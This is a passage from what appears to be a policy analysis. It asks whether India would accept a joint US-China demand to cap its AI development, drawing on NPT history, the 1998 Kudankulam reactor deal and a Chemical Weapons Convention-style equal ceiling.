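| Joint, several years later, when the chips and models have aged (R = 5) | 75 | Accepts | Accepts |

In this example, a joint demand triples India's loss from refusing. But it may also raise H, because two powers telling India what it may not build would closely resemble the division that India rejected in 1968. In the third row, India gives in if it sees the demand as a commercial matter and refuses if it sees it as a matter of status. Ministers might refuse at first but become unable to keep refusing as the chips aged.

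India's refusal to sign the NPT is a poor guide to how long India could resist such a demand. The two superpowers wrote that treaty together but attached no penalty for staying out, and the United States kept selling India reactor fuel until after the 1974 test. An AI treaty that embargoed chips to countries outside it would hurt India from the first year.

Suppliers find it hard to stay united. In 1998, a month after India's nuclear tests, Russia renewed an agreement to build two large reactors at Kudankulam in southern India. Washington objected, but Moscow argued that its 1988 contract predated the suppliers' 1992 rule. An American and Chinese embargo on India would similarly tempt each country to break it. China could win a huge market by quietly letting its companies publish better models, and the United States could win a partner against China by selling chips. Each would suspect the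 other of doing so, and India would have good reason to encourage both.

The United States and China could also make their joint demand less insulting to India by following the example of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Every country would face the same ceiling, and inspectors would come from an organisation in which every member has a vote. The two powers would have to retire any of their own models above the ceiling or give India equal use of them. India would then find it much harder to call the treaty discriminatory, but the two powers would give up most of what makes a joint agreement attractive to them.
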